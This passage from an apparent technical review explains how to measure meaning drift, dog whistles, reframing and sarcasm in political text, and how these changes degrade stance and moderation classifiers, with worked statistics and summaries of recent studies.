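The raw distance can mislead when a word has several senses. Suppose that two uses of "gammon" in the same sense are 0.2 apart on average, and that two uses in different senses are 0.6 apart. If insults rise from 10% of uses to 70%, the distance between the periods is 0.46. A word whose uses divide evenly between two senses in both periods scores 0.40, although nothing about it has changed. Subtracting the typical distance within each period solves this:

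$$\Delta=d(\text{old},\text{new})-\tfrac12\big[d(\text{old},\text{old})+d(\text{new},\text{new})\big]$$

This is half the squared MMD from the previous section, applied to one word with cosine similarity. The evenly divided word now scores zero and "gammon" scores 0.144.

In this example, $\Delta$ equals 0.4 times the square of the change in the share of insults. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore scores 0.004, which would be hard to tell from noise. The indicator works best once a new sense is already common, so it is a poor early warning. Like a classifier's confidence, it also can't detect a change if people write the same sentences but mean them differently.

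### How well do the metrics predict accuracy?

Chang and colleagues also measure structural drift, which covers grammar. They replace each word with its part of speech and calculate how predictable the sequence is from the training data:

$$D_{\text{struct}}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{train}}(\text{tag}_i\mid \text{tag}_{i-1},\dots,\text{tag}_{i-4})$$

where $m$ is the number of tags. They then tested whether the three metrics could predict a classifier's accuracy on new data without new labels. None of the data was political. One task was to rate Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other was natural language inference, where a model decides how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another.

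For each classifier, a simple statistical model used a text's three drift scores to estimate the probability that the classifier would answer correctly. The model was fitted only on labelled texts like the training data. Averaging its estimates over texts from another year, product category or source predicted the classifier's accuracy on those texts.

The table compares the typical errors of these predictions with the errors from assuming that accuracy stays the same. The errors in points are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and relative errors.

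| Test | Average change in accuracy | Error when assuming no change | Error with the three metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of other product categories | −1.04 points | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Reviews from later years | −0.20 points | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Inference on text from other sources | −1.83 points | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |

The metrics helped in all three tests, but on later years the improvement was only about a tenth of a point, and each metric used alone did worse than assuming no change. There was hardly any loss to predict, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether the metrics would have predicted a loss as large as the 29.6 points found when classifying politicians' tweets by party.

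Chang and colleagues also tested whether the metrics could rank individual texts by how likely the classifier was to be right. For reviews from later years, the metrics ranked a correctly classified text above a misclassified one 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Distances between embeddings from the fine-tuned classifier did so 83.4% of the time. But when used to predict overall accuracy, those distances had more than twice the error of assuming that accuracy had not changed. They can therefore help decide which posts people should label first, but are not a usable measure of the system's accuracy.

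All these metrics measure changes in the texts. When a word gains a political sense, the correct label for a text that uses it can also change, and Chang and colleagues leave that kind of change to future work.

### Words that keep their old meaning

*HALTT* shows how much filtering it takes to produce a reliable list of words with both a harmless and a hostile sense. The researchers started from nine existing lists of abusive words and used two large text collections, one of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and one of online posts from 2001 to 2024.

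| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep words with a usable entry in Wiktionary, an online dictionary | 6,696 |
| Keep words with neutral and derogatory senses that occur in both collections | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model judge the definitions, with the word hidden | 522 |
| Have two larger models judge which words were hateful in the early 20th century and which are today | 23 |
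| Have researchers read the definitions and examples | 19 |

The 19 words have 117 senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. People still use "snowflake" for weather and "tart" for food, so a filter that blocked every occurrence of the words would remove many harmless posts. A method that looks for one meaning replacing another would miss these words, because their neutral meanings remain in use.

The language models were inconsistent at the fifth step. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they selected, and runs of different models on about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its selections and kept the words that appeared in both models' pools. This recovered all five words they had chosen in advance as controls. The check is a little weak, because the historical prompt included one of the five, "snowflake", as an example of an inoffensive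 word.

*HALTT* also warns that language models tend to interpret old uses of a word in its current hostile sense. It cites earlier research and doesn't measure the effect, but using a current model to label old posts could understate the rise in hostile use. Suppose 10% of a word's uses were hostile at launch and 70% are now. If the model labels 40% of the old uses hostile, the rise looks like 30 percentage points instead of 60. A team can avoid this by having people label a sample at launch and keeping those labels.

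The method can't give early warning of a new insult, because it starts with words that are already on an abuse list and have a derogatory sense in Wiktionary. Most of the 19 words also aren't specifically political.

### Following whole topics

A team that doesn't know which words to examine could start with topics that are changing quickly. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* groups each month's comments into 50 clusters and links similar clusters across months, which produces 1,005 topics. A topic's displacement is the distance between its first and last positions.

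The "conspiracy" topic moved furthest, at 0.387. "Government" moved 0.353 and "republican" 0.351, while "music" moved only 0.038 and "team" 0.044. Random monthly movement can also carry a topic far from where it started, so the researchers tested whether each topic moved in a consistent direction. "Government" passed this test (p = 0.004), but "conspiracy" (p = 0.285) and "republican" (p = 0.119) did not. With 1,005 topics, about 50 would pass at the 5% level by chance if none had a real direction.

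The distances between topics may be more informative than how far each topic has moved. The "racism" topic moved closer to discussions of police, religion and women over the years. A moderation team could respond by labelling more posts where these subjects overlap. The researchers suggest using such shifts as early warnings that word lists and classifiers will go out of date, but they didn't test any classifier, so it is unknown how often the warnings would be correct.

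### When speakers adapt to the rules

Coded terms differ from other new vocabulary because speakers have a reason to change them once outsiders understand them. The best evidence about politicians comes from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024), which collected dog whistles from Reddit and from US congressional speeches since 1900. It summarises historical research on how American politicians turned to coded appeals after the civil rights era made open racism less acceptable. The paper's own data fits this account, with coded language in Congress rising sharply after 1960 and peaking around debates on welfare and tax.

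The data can't show how much of the rise was adaptation. Kruk and colleagues searched for terms from a glossary published in 2023, which probably leaves out codes that politicians had abandoned by then. This would make coded language look rarer in the early decades than it was. They found less of it in Congress before the 1990s than they expected, and suggest that politicians used it more in campaign speeches and advertisements. A monitor that covers only one setting could miss coded language used in others.

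Enforcement on social media can produce a similar cycle. When a platform acts against a recognisable term, some users switch to wording that looks ordinary. Moderators eventually learn the new meaning, and the wording changes again. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes this replacement of recognised code words as a persistent problem for detectors built on fixed lists.

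Because of this cycle, the frequency of a banned term is a poor measure of a rule's success. Suppose the term's use falls by 80% after a new rule, but the share of hostile posts in a random labelled sample falls only from 6% to 5%. Users are probably expressing most of the hostility in different words. If the hostile share had also fallen by 80%, it would be more plausible that the rule had reduced hostility.

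A burst of new in-group words is weak evidence of evasion by itself, because such words can also signal membership. De Kock and colleagues think the vocabulary on Incels signals membership more than it conceals meaning, while Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols that outsiders can't easily decode.

### Recognising terms that are already known

Language models are fairly good at recognising coded uses of a term when they are given the term and its hidden meaning. Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a term, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it as a code. They repeated the request and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On a small set of human-labelled examples, about 96% of the uses that GPT-4 marked as coded were in fact coded.

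They then applied the method to 100,000 passages and obtained 16,550 coded uses of 298 dog whistles. In a manual check of 400 of these, precision was 85.3%, about ten points lower than in the small test. In most of the clear errors, the speaker used the term with its hidden meaning but without the explicit aim of discriminating against anyone. In other cases the glossary was out of date. For example, it listed "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users aimed the word at liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%. The check did not measure how many coded uses the method missed.

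Without the hint, the task is much harder. On 100 texts, half of them with a dog whistle, the best overall model (Google's Gemini, with examples in the prompt) was 86.7% accurate at detecting whether one was present. That fell to 75.5% when it also had to identify the term and 73.5% when it had to define it. Paid online workers scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%, even though they could choose the terms and definitions from a list. Ordinary annotators therefore won't necessarily do better than a model at this task.

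de Kock and colleagues tested a related skill, whether models could tell in-group words from other words. They used a statistical method to select 3,050 candidates from each forum, and experts confirmed 1,401 on Incels and 399 on Stormfront. The best model, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront.

The difference in scores is misleading because the base rates differ so much. Labelling every candidate as in-group language would score 63% on Incels but only 23% on Stormfront, by the earlier formula for a model that always gives the same answer. The model therefore beat this baseline by far more on Stormfront, even though its score there was lower.

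Recent examples helped the models interpret the words, as they did with Korean neologisms. Llama-3.3 defined words from Incels correctly 44.7% of the time when given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% of the time when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. On Stormfront, it reached 73.5%. The posts have to use the word in the relevant sense. For "apache", which is also a transphobic meme, all ten examples were about real helicopters.

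Further pretraining on posts from the forums also helped, though the results of further pretraining were disappointing for most political classification tasks. It raised a classifier's macro F1 from 56.4 to about 60 when rating how radical a text was. Posts from Incels helped as much as posts from Stormfront, even though the test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right, so the benefit probably came from seeing extremist writing in general rather than from learning particular codes.

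### Discovering terms that are missing from the list

Discovery is the task that a watchlist needs most. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, built a test for it. A system receives a large collection of posts and 20% of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the other 80%. The score is $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight than recall in order to limit the work for human reviewers:

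$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

The test uses three sets of posts. The first is the Reddit part of Kruk and colleagues' dataset, where every post should contain a dog whistle. The second is about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right, and the third is seven million tweets.

Earlier methods mostly looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known coded terms, or that a language model predicted in their place. Sasse and colleagues say these methods scored below 5%, although one reached 5.9% on Reddit. Their own system, EarShot, first finds posts similar in overall meaning to posts with known dog whistles. In one version, a language model then lists the coded terms in those posts. In another, a classifier discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program picks out terms from the rest.

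| Setting | Best earlier $F_{0.5}$ | EarShot $F_{0.5}$ | EarShot precision | EarShot recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9% | 23.3% | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab | 1.9% | 5.7% | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| Twitter | 2.5% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The gains range from about 2 to 17 points, but the Twitter result is still very poor. The published percentages are consistent with EarShot finding two of 136 hidden terms in about 20 suggestions. The version that asks a language model directly found about 82 of them, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct, which implies a list of roughly 8,700 candidates.

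Even the Twitter setting is easier than real monitoring, because Sasse and colleagues made sure that one million of the seven million tweets (14%) contained a known term. On the other hand, the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the scoring counts a real dog whistle as an error if it isn't in the glossary.

Recently coined terms were among the hardest to find, and the best systems usually returned older, better-known ones, which is a serious weakness in a discovery tool. EarShot did find some terms outside the glossary, but people have to review them. For example, Sasse and colleagues count "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" among the new dog whistles from Gab. Some users there may well give these words an antisemitic meaning, but a filter that treated them as codes elsewhere would flag a lot of ordinary political criticism.

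### Results with stronger models

Newer models recognise coded language better, though the 2026 tests don't focus on politics. Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 44.8% contained coded expressions. With a plain prompt, the models' macro F1 ranged from 0.771 to 0.816. Adding a description of the general ways people disguise meaning raised the range to 0.822–0.839. Two conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts scored about 0.67 when the test posts were found using different search terms from the training posts.

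Coded language is much rarer than 44.8% in ordinary traffic. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, found it in only 19 of the 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews they read, or 0.35%. The rate in political discussion is surely different, but the example shows how low the base rate can be.

The best published scores for GPT-5.4 imply that it found about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If 1% of political posts are coded, then among 10,000 posts the model would find 77 of the 100 coded ones and wrongly flag about 960 others, so only one flag in 13 would be correct. At the rate in the restaurant reviews, only one flag in 37 would be correct. The real figures may be somewhat better, because Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with suspicious-looking words, and such posts are easier to flag by mistake than average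 ones.

### How much human review does a watchlist need?

Tracking involves finding new terms and checking whether known ones have changed, and the workload of finding new terms is harder to predict. In the forum study by de Kock and colleagues, an expert had to review about two candidates for each confirmed word on Incels and about eight on Stormfront, both specialised communities with a dense private vocabulary. On the Twitter data of Sasse and colleagues, the short list contained ten candidates for each correct term and missed almost all the terms. The long list found 60% of them, but reviewing it would take about 290 hours at two minutes per candidate.

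Few teams could do that every month. Most would have to review only the candidates that are spreading fastest or that appear in topics where mistakes do the most harm, and they would miss others. The reviewers also need to know the community. De Kock and colleagues employed doctoral researchers who specialise in the rhetoric of these groups, and gave them ten examples of each word in use.

Checking known terms takes less work than finding new ones. Suppose a term was hostile in 10% of its uses at launch and the team wants to detect a rise to 30%. It can read 25 random uses a month and raise an alarm if at least six are hostile. This has an 81% chance of detecting the rise in a given month and a 3% chance of a false alarm. For a watchlist of 40 terms, the team would read 1,000 posts a month, or do 2,000 readings if two people judge each post, and get about one false alarm a month. If a term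 has fewer than 25 uses a month, a reviewer can read them all.

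## How can shifts in framing and in what speakers mean be tracked?

A team can track framing by regularly counting which frames each political actor and each side uses on each issue. Changes in what speakers mean are harder to track, because the text can look the same and often only people who know the community recognise the change. A watchlist of terms won't reliably reveal either kind of change, since every word in a reframed argument or a sarcastic post may be familiar.

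### What counts as a frame

In a widely cited definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. In the Cold War frame, for example, American news presented certain foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended US support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these four functions, though many perform none.

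Omission matters as much as selection in this account. An article that discusses asylum only as a cost to taxpayers draws attention away from why people fled, even if all its figures are right. Entman also cautions that a frame found in a text may not have influenced anyone, so frame counts measure what people publish, not what their readers come to believe.

Counting frames requires a fixed list of categories. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) developed the best-known list in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* to study how frames evolve and spread between issues. It has 15 categories: economic; capacity and resources; morality; fairness and equality; legality; policy evaluation; crime and punishment; security and defence; health and safety; quality of life; cultural identity; public opinion; politics (such as lobbying and elections); international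 reputation and regulation; and other.

In *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) applied the list to thousands of US newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Annotators marked the passages that suggested each frame and chose one primary frame for each article. They used the "other" category in fewer than 10% of cases, so the list covers these issues well. But its categories are broad enough that a demand to deport offenders and a complaint about assaults in detention centres could both count as crime and punishment, although they support opposite policies.

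### How a frame becomes a shortcut

Framing an issue is different from taking a side on it. Card and colleagues note that advocates and opponents of same-sex marriage may both try to control whether people see the issue as mainly about politics, law or ethics. But at any given time the two sides usually favour different frames, so a text's frame helps to predict its author's side.

*Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (2020) describes a classifier that predicts whether a news source is liberal or conservative from how strongly its articles invoke moral values such as care and authority. Emphasis on authority helped predict a source's side in articles about elections but not in those about immigration, so the link between a frame and a political side has to be measured separately for each issue. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) infers politicians' ideology from their choice of words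 on shared topics, and warns that what a word signals can change with context.

A stance classifier can learn the same connection without anyone intending it. During training, it adjusts its weights to reduce errors on the labelled examples, and relying on words associated with a frame may reduce those errors as effectively as relying on explicit statements of support or opposition. The German ideology classifier that Schneider and colleagues built shows signs of this problem. One tweet quotes a line about overcoming "male society" and adds that the Social Democrats' programme also contains it. The classifier labels the tweet left-wing solely because of the quoted words. It would presumably do the same if a conservative had quoted the line to attack it.

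Suppose that 60% of posts against abortion restrictions talk about protecting women, but only 10% of posts in favour of restrictions do. If each side writes half the posts, 86% of the posts with this frame oppose restrictions, so a classifier can predict a post's position fairly well from the frame alone. Now suppose that supporters of restrictions adopt the frame and use it in 70% of their posts. Only 46% of the posts with the frame now oppose restrictions, so a classifier that relied on it would be wrong more often than right. The relationship between the label and the feature the classifier learned has changed, even though the correct label for any complete post may be the same as before.

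### Movements that changed their frames

This example is hypothetical, but the change it describes did happen. *The Fetal Personhood Frame*, a post on a George Washington University blog, recounts how American opponents of abortion traditionally argued that a fetus is a person with a right to life. Around the turn of the century, activists began to argue as well that abortion harms women and that restrictions protect them. The post cites Amanda Roberti's analysis of 1,706 restrictions proposed in the 50 states from 2008 to 2017, which found the pro-woman frame in 70% of them and the fetal personhood frame in only 38%. (Some used both.)

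The change did not extend to everyone on that side. The post's author also examined documents about a 2019 revision of the rules for federal family-planning funds. Fetal personhood appeared in 43% of the supportive public comments and in most of the White House documents, but supporters at a congressional hearing didn't use it once. The author suggests that either the newer frame never reached ordinary members of the movement or some groups had gone back to the older one. We can't tell which from these figures, because the comparison is between state bills on one hand and public comments and presidential statements on the other. To detect a change over time, a team needs texts of the same kind from the same actors in both periods.

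Reframing can also be planned. *Talking to the Middle*, a guide from the American think tank Third Way, advised supporters of same-sex marriage to emphasise commitment and responsibility instead of rights and benefits. In its poll, 58% of respondents said that "couples like you" might marry to publicly acknowledge their love and commitment, and 22% chose rights and benefits. *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson 2011) describes a national campaign built on this message. A classifier that had learned to associate "rights" with supporters and "commitment" with defenders of traditional marriage could have misclassified supporters who adopted the new language. These documents show the strategy but not how far ordinary supporters changed their language.

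### Two indicators for each issue and actor

The first indicator is the distribution of frames in one actor's texts on one issue. Let $P$ be the shares of the frames at launch, $Q$ the shares now, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_f P_f\log_2\frac{P_f}{M_f}+\tfrac12\sum_f Q_f\log_2\frac{Q_f}{M_f}$$

It is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no frame in common.

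Suppose a party's statements on asylum use three frames. At launch, 50% are about cost, 30% about fairness and 20% about security. A year later the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The averages across the two dates are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The fairness term is zero in both sums because that share did not change. The first sum, which compares the launch shares with the averages, is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.4)+0.2\log_2(0.2/0.3)$, or 0.044. The second, which compares the later shares with the averages, is $0.3\log_2(0.3/0.4)+0.4\log_2(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.042. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.043 bits.

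A divergence of 0.043 sounds small for a change in which security statements doubled, so it needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce. With $n$ independent texts in each period, chance produces a divergence above roughly $c/(2.77n)$ only 5% of the time, where $c$ is 5.99 for three frames and 23.7 for fifteen. With three frames, 0.043 is therefore borderline at 50 texts per period and clearly above the threshold at 500. With all 15 frames, it takes about 200 texts per period to reach the borderline. The divergence also doesn't show which frame grew, so the team should report the shares alongside it.

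A large divergence may only reflect the news. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (2020) compared left-wing and right-wing outlets before and after major events and found that both sides turned to frames related to the event. After a school shooting, for example, the left discussed the shooter's white identity and the right discussed mental health. Comparing single weeks would pick up many of these short-lived shifts. Comparing several months with the same months a year earlier would remove some of them, though not the effect of an election.

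The second indicator is the link between a frame and a position. For two sides, A and B, one simple version is

$$\ell(f)=\log_2\frac{P(f\mid A)}{P(f\mid B)}$$

In the abortion example, with A as the opponents of restrictions, the frame about protecting women starts at $\log_2(0.6/0.1)$, or 2.6, and falls to $\log_2(0.6/0.7)$, or −0.2. The negative value means the frame is now slightly more typical of the other side. The value doesn't change when one side merely posts more, because the formula uses shares within each side.

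This is the more useful indicator for predicting classifier failures. A frame can become more popular with both sides equally, which raises the divergence but leaves the shortcut as good as before. It can also move from one side to the other while its total share stays flat, so totals over all actors would miss it. (Separate distributions for the two sides would reveal it, and $\ell$ can be calculated directly from them.)

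Each text's position has to come from a source other than the stance classifier under test, such as the author's party, a recorded vote or a human reader. If the classifier labels every post about protecting women as opposing restrictions, and the team calculates $\ell$ from those labels, the link will look as strong as before even if it has weakened.

### Measuring frames with a language model

Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) show in *Framing Migration* how much text a team can now cover. They collected 118,603 UK parliamentary statements that mention migration and used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, to discard those that were not about migration to the UK. They built a list of 61 frames from earlier research and a smaller model's suggestions, which experts merged and edited. Qwen then labelled each remaining statement with frames from the list and a stance towards migrants.

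The analysis by party covers the 1950s to July 2025. "Illegal immigration" and "border control" were the most prominent frames throughout, and both parties used them more in the 2020s, especially the Conservatives. Racial discrimination was a major frame for Labour in the 1980s but a minor one for both parties from the 1990s. Over time, Labour also spoke less about national law and more about migrants' human rights, which reached about 15% of its contributions in recent decades.

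Labour tended to emphasise border control more when in government. A party classifier trained while Labour was in opposition might therefore label a Labour minister's speeches on border control as Conservative. A change of president probably caused similar errors in the classifier of American politicians' tweets.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how frames relate to stance. Border control and illegal immigration were typical of statements against migrants, while human rights and international cooperation were typical of supportive ones. This is close to the second indicator, but they pooled the statements, so the comparison doesn't show whether any frame's link to a stance changed over the decades.

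The accuracy check is limited for a study of change. One annotator reviewed the 342 frame labels that Qwen gave to 100 random statements and judged 89% of them correct. This measures precision but not how many frames the model missed. If the sample were spread evenly over 75 years, it would include about 45 labels per decade, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The check might therefore not detect that the model was noticeably worse on speeches from the 1950s than on recent ones. Qwen also assigned 3.4 frames per statement on average, so the frame rates add up to far more than 100%. To use the divergence formula on data like this, a team would have to choose one primary frame per text or compare each frame's rate separately.

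### When the frame classifier drifts

Any tool that counts frames is itself a classifier whose errors can change, even though the frame classifier in the earlier tests lost accuracy slowly. New wording may make the tool unreliable just when a team is relying on it to detect a change in framing.

Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the texts with a security frame and wrongly assigns the frame to 5% of the others. At launch, 20% of texts have the frame. The classifier reports $0.8\times0.2+0.05\times0.8$, or 20%, because its errors cancel. A year later, 40% of texts have the frame, but many use wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, so it finds only 50% of them. It now reports $0.5\times0.4+0.05\times0.6$, or 23%. The chart shows a rise of three percentage points even though the share of texts with the frame has doubled.

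A sample of human labels can correct this. If $m$ is the share that the classifier reports, $r$ the share of true cases it finds and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the true share is

$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

The error rates have to come from recent texts. The formula gives $(0.23-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or 24%, with the launch rates, which is still badly wrong, and $(0.23-0.05)/(0.50-0.05)$, or 40%, with the current rates.

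The correction that Zhang and colleagues apply to error rates gives the same answer on average. Here the team starts with the share of all texts that the classifier assigns to the frame, then adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in a recent random sample. With 200 labelled texts, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Using only the 200 human labels would give 3.5, so by this stage the classifier adds almost no precision. If it had kept its launch accuracy, the standard error would be 2.3. A team that calculates the standard error with and without the classifier can see when the classifier is no longer worth running.

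### Irony, indirect dissent and reclaimed slurs

Unlike a frame, a speaker's meaning may not be visible in the text. Zaghouani describes "pragmatic misreading", in which a system takes irony, satire, indirect speech or a respectful form of address as literal endorsement. For example, if sarcastic praise of a leader becomes more common, a sentiment classifier will show growing approval. Zaghouani gives no error rates for these forms.

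Indirect dissent is better documented. Ghafouri and colleagues found many more statements in the UK than in the US that combine support for migrants with restriction, and link this to a British norm against open hostility. In a 1968 example, a speaker asks for a fair deal for immigrants already in the country, then argues that the number of dependants joining them "must be limited". Two language models first labelled this statement mixed. When the researchers asked Qwen for the speaker's final intent, it changed the label to anti-solidarity, their term for statements that favour restricting or excluding migrants. Most of the mixed statements ended up in that category. A system that measures tone could therefore report that a debate has softened when speakers have only become more careful about their wording.

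Reclaimed slurs pose the reverse problem, since the words look hostile but the speaker uses them to express pride or solidarity. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, organised a competition to detect reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 social media texts from 2020 to 2022. Five native speakers labelled each text, and the majority label was final. The agreement score in the table, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. The last column gives the approximate score of a system that never detects reclamation.

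| Language | Reclaimed share | Agreement (alpha) | Best macro F1 | Macro F1 of "never reclaimed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19.1% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 15.1% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| English | 8.6% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The Italian result is impressive, but probably fragile. Respelled forms of one common Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while 451 of 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed. A classifier could therefore do well by learning which words and spellings go with reclaimed use. If hostile users adopted the respelled forms, that shortcut would fail, just as a frame stops being a reliable cue when the other side adopts it. The English scores are harder to interpret because the annotators agreed barely more often than chance, which makes their labels a poor standard for judging any system.

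A slogan can also change function while keeping its spelling, like the one in earlier examples that became a taunt. Its new meaning then depends on where people post it and what they are replying to, such as reports of attacks on migrants.

### Zaghouani's evaluation matrix

Zaghouani's matrix is a starting point for testing this kind of understanding. The accompanying text refers to nine dimensions, but the matrix lists eight.

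| Dimension | Main proposed measurements |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic competence | Test cases written with local annotators, with errors reported by type of speech act |
| Genre recognition | Errors across genres, such as sermons and parliamentary debate, on matched topics |
| Ontology alignment | Expert judgements of whether a political concept means the same in two settings |
| Multilingual robustness | Separate scores by language and dialect |
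| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the system abstains on ambiguous input |
| Cultural fidelity | Human ratings of whether outputs preserve meaning and dissent |
| Democratic safety | Differences in error rates between groups |
| Contestability and accountability | Outcomes of appeals, time to correct errors, and whether known errors recur |

Which dimensions matter most depends on the application. Zaghouani suggests that content moderation should emphasise pragmatic competence and multilingual robustness, while summaries of public consultations should prioritise cultural fidelity and democratic safety.

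Zaghouani illustrates how the matrix would work with a system that detects stance in Swiss political comments in German, French and Italian. The comments could come from X-Stance, a dataset of 67,000 comments on more than 150 political questions. Evaluators would test whether the system recognises opposition expressed through rhetorical questions or hedged disagreement, which differ between the language communities. They would also test whether it treats "cantonal autonomy" appropriately, since the phrase carries different institutional weight in German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. Finally, they would check whether its confidence is lower in Italian, where it has less training data, and whether its errors disproportionately affect speakers of minority languages.

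Zaghouani acknowledges that nobody has validated the matrix against a deployed system, and the Swiss example reports no results. One of its expectations has some indirect support. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) applied a stance model trained mostly on German comments from X-Stance to the Swiss government's voting booklets. Texts on two pension reforms looked slightly more balanced in French and Italian than in German. The paper suggests that the model may have been less certain in those languages, which would pull its scores towards the middle, but texts on a third proposal scored almost the same in all three languages. If the explanation is right, the same thing could happen over time in one language. As the vocabulary became less familiar to the model, a politician's measured position would move towards the centre even if their views had not changed.

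### Turning pragmatic tests into indicators

The matrix compares systems across cultures, but a team can adapt parts of it to detect change by repeating the same tests at intervals. The most direct tests use minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in a pragmatic cue. For example, one text might read "The minister has kept every promise" and the other might add an emoji that local users treat as a sign of sarcasm. A sentiment classifier should label the first positive and the second negative.

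The cues go out of date too, so local annotators need to write new pairs regularly, and the team should keep the old ones. Suppose a system labels the sarcastic version correctly in 80% of 100 old pairs but in only 60% of 100 new ones. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new pairs could still be harder for an unrelated reason, such as an obscure topic, and the literal versions help to check this. If the system does equally well on the old and new literal versions, it is probably missing the new cues.

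To measure how common each form is in real traffic, which written pairs can't show, annotators can label the speech act in a sample of real posts (sincere praise, sarcastic praise, rhetorical question, threat and so on), and the team can calculate the system's error rate for each type. Suppose sarcastic praise makes up 3% of posts and the system misclassifies 80% of it, so these errors affect 2.4% of all posts. If sarcastic praise rises to 9%, they affect 7.2%, even though the error rate on sarcastic praise hasn't changed. Tracking both frequency and error rate separates changes in how people write from changes in the system's accuracy. Rare forms, like rare terms, need a larger or more targeted sample.

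Another indicator is how often annotators change their labels when given more context. They label each post by itself, then again after seeing the thread and the author's profile. If they change 5% of their labels at launch and 15% a year later, posts have come to depend more on context, and a classifier that sees only the text lacks more of the information it needs. With 200 posts each time, a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

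The team can run the same comparison on the system, but a changed label isn't necessarily an improvement. Ferrando and colleagues let participants in part of their competition add the authors' profile descriptions, expecting this to help because reclamation depends heavily on who is speaking. Macro F1 fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons with text-only versions. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Participants blamed noise from generic descriptions such as "Music lover". So a team should count how many changed labels agree with human readers who had the same context, as well as how many labels changed.

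### Rising disagreement among annotators

When a phrase acquires a second meaning, some annotators will learn of it before others, so disagreement may rise before the majority label changes. Zaghouani recommends treating disagreement as information instead of noise. Card and colleagues take a similar view of disagreement about frames. Two of their annotators agreed on every economic passage in a newspaper editorial about immigration, but one coded its first paragraph as a policy proposal and the other as public opinion, both of which are reasonable readings.

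Much of the disagreement between annotators may still be noise, and the same project provides evidence for this. Annotators first coded immigration articles with little feedback and with guidelines that were still changing. Later, a largely new group coded the same articles with mature guidelines, regular feedback and discussions of disputed cases. Agreement on the primary frame rose significantly. Card and colleagues caution that this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it shows that agreement can change for reasons unrelated to political language. New, untrained annotators could similarly lower agreement, and the drop could be mistaken for cultural drift.

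Agreement scores also depend on the base rate, which here is the share of posts that are hostile. Suppose every annotator independently recognises 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of the posts are hostile, alpha is about 0.72. If a tenth are hostile, alpha falls to about 0.56, even though the annotators are equally accurate and disagree on fewer posts (10% instead of 14%). A team should therefore compare agreement on sets with the same mix of classes, or report the raw rate of disagreement within each class.

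The choice of annotator can also greatly affect measured agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues compared their model's stance labels with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was 0.69 between the model and the first annotator, 0.35 between the model and the second, and 0.42 between the two annotators. If a team replaced the first annotator with the second between two audits, its system would seem to have deteriorated badly.

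Disagreement along political lines is more informative than disagreement in general. If annotators disagree only because of noise, two from opposite sides should disagree about as often as two from the same side. Suppose five left-leaning and five right-leaning annotators read a post with a disputed slogan, and four on the left but only one on the right call it hostile. Pairs from the same side disagree 40% of the time, and pairs from opposite sides 68%. On a single post, a split like this could easily be chance, so the team should average the comparison over many posts with the same slogan. If the gap persists and grows from one audit to the next, it is evidence that the two sides now understand the slogan differently.

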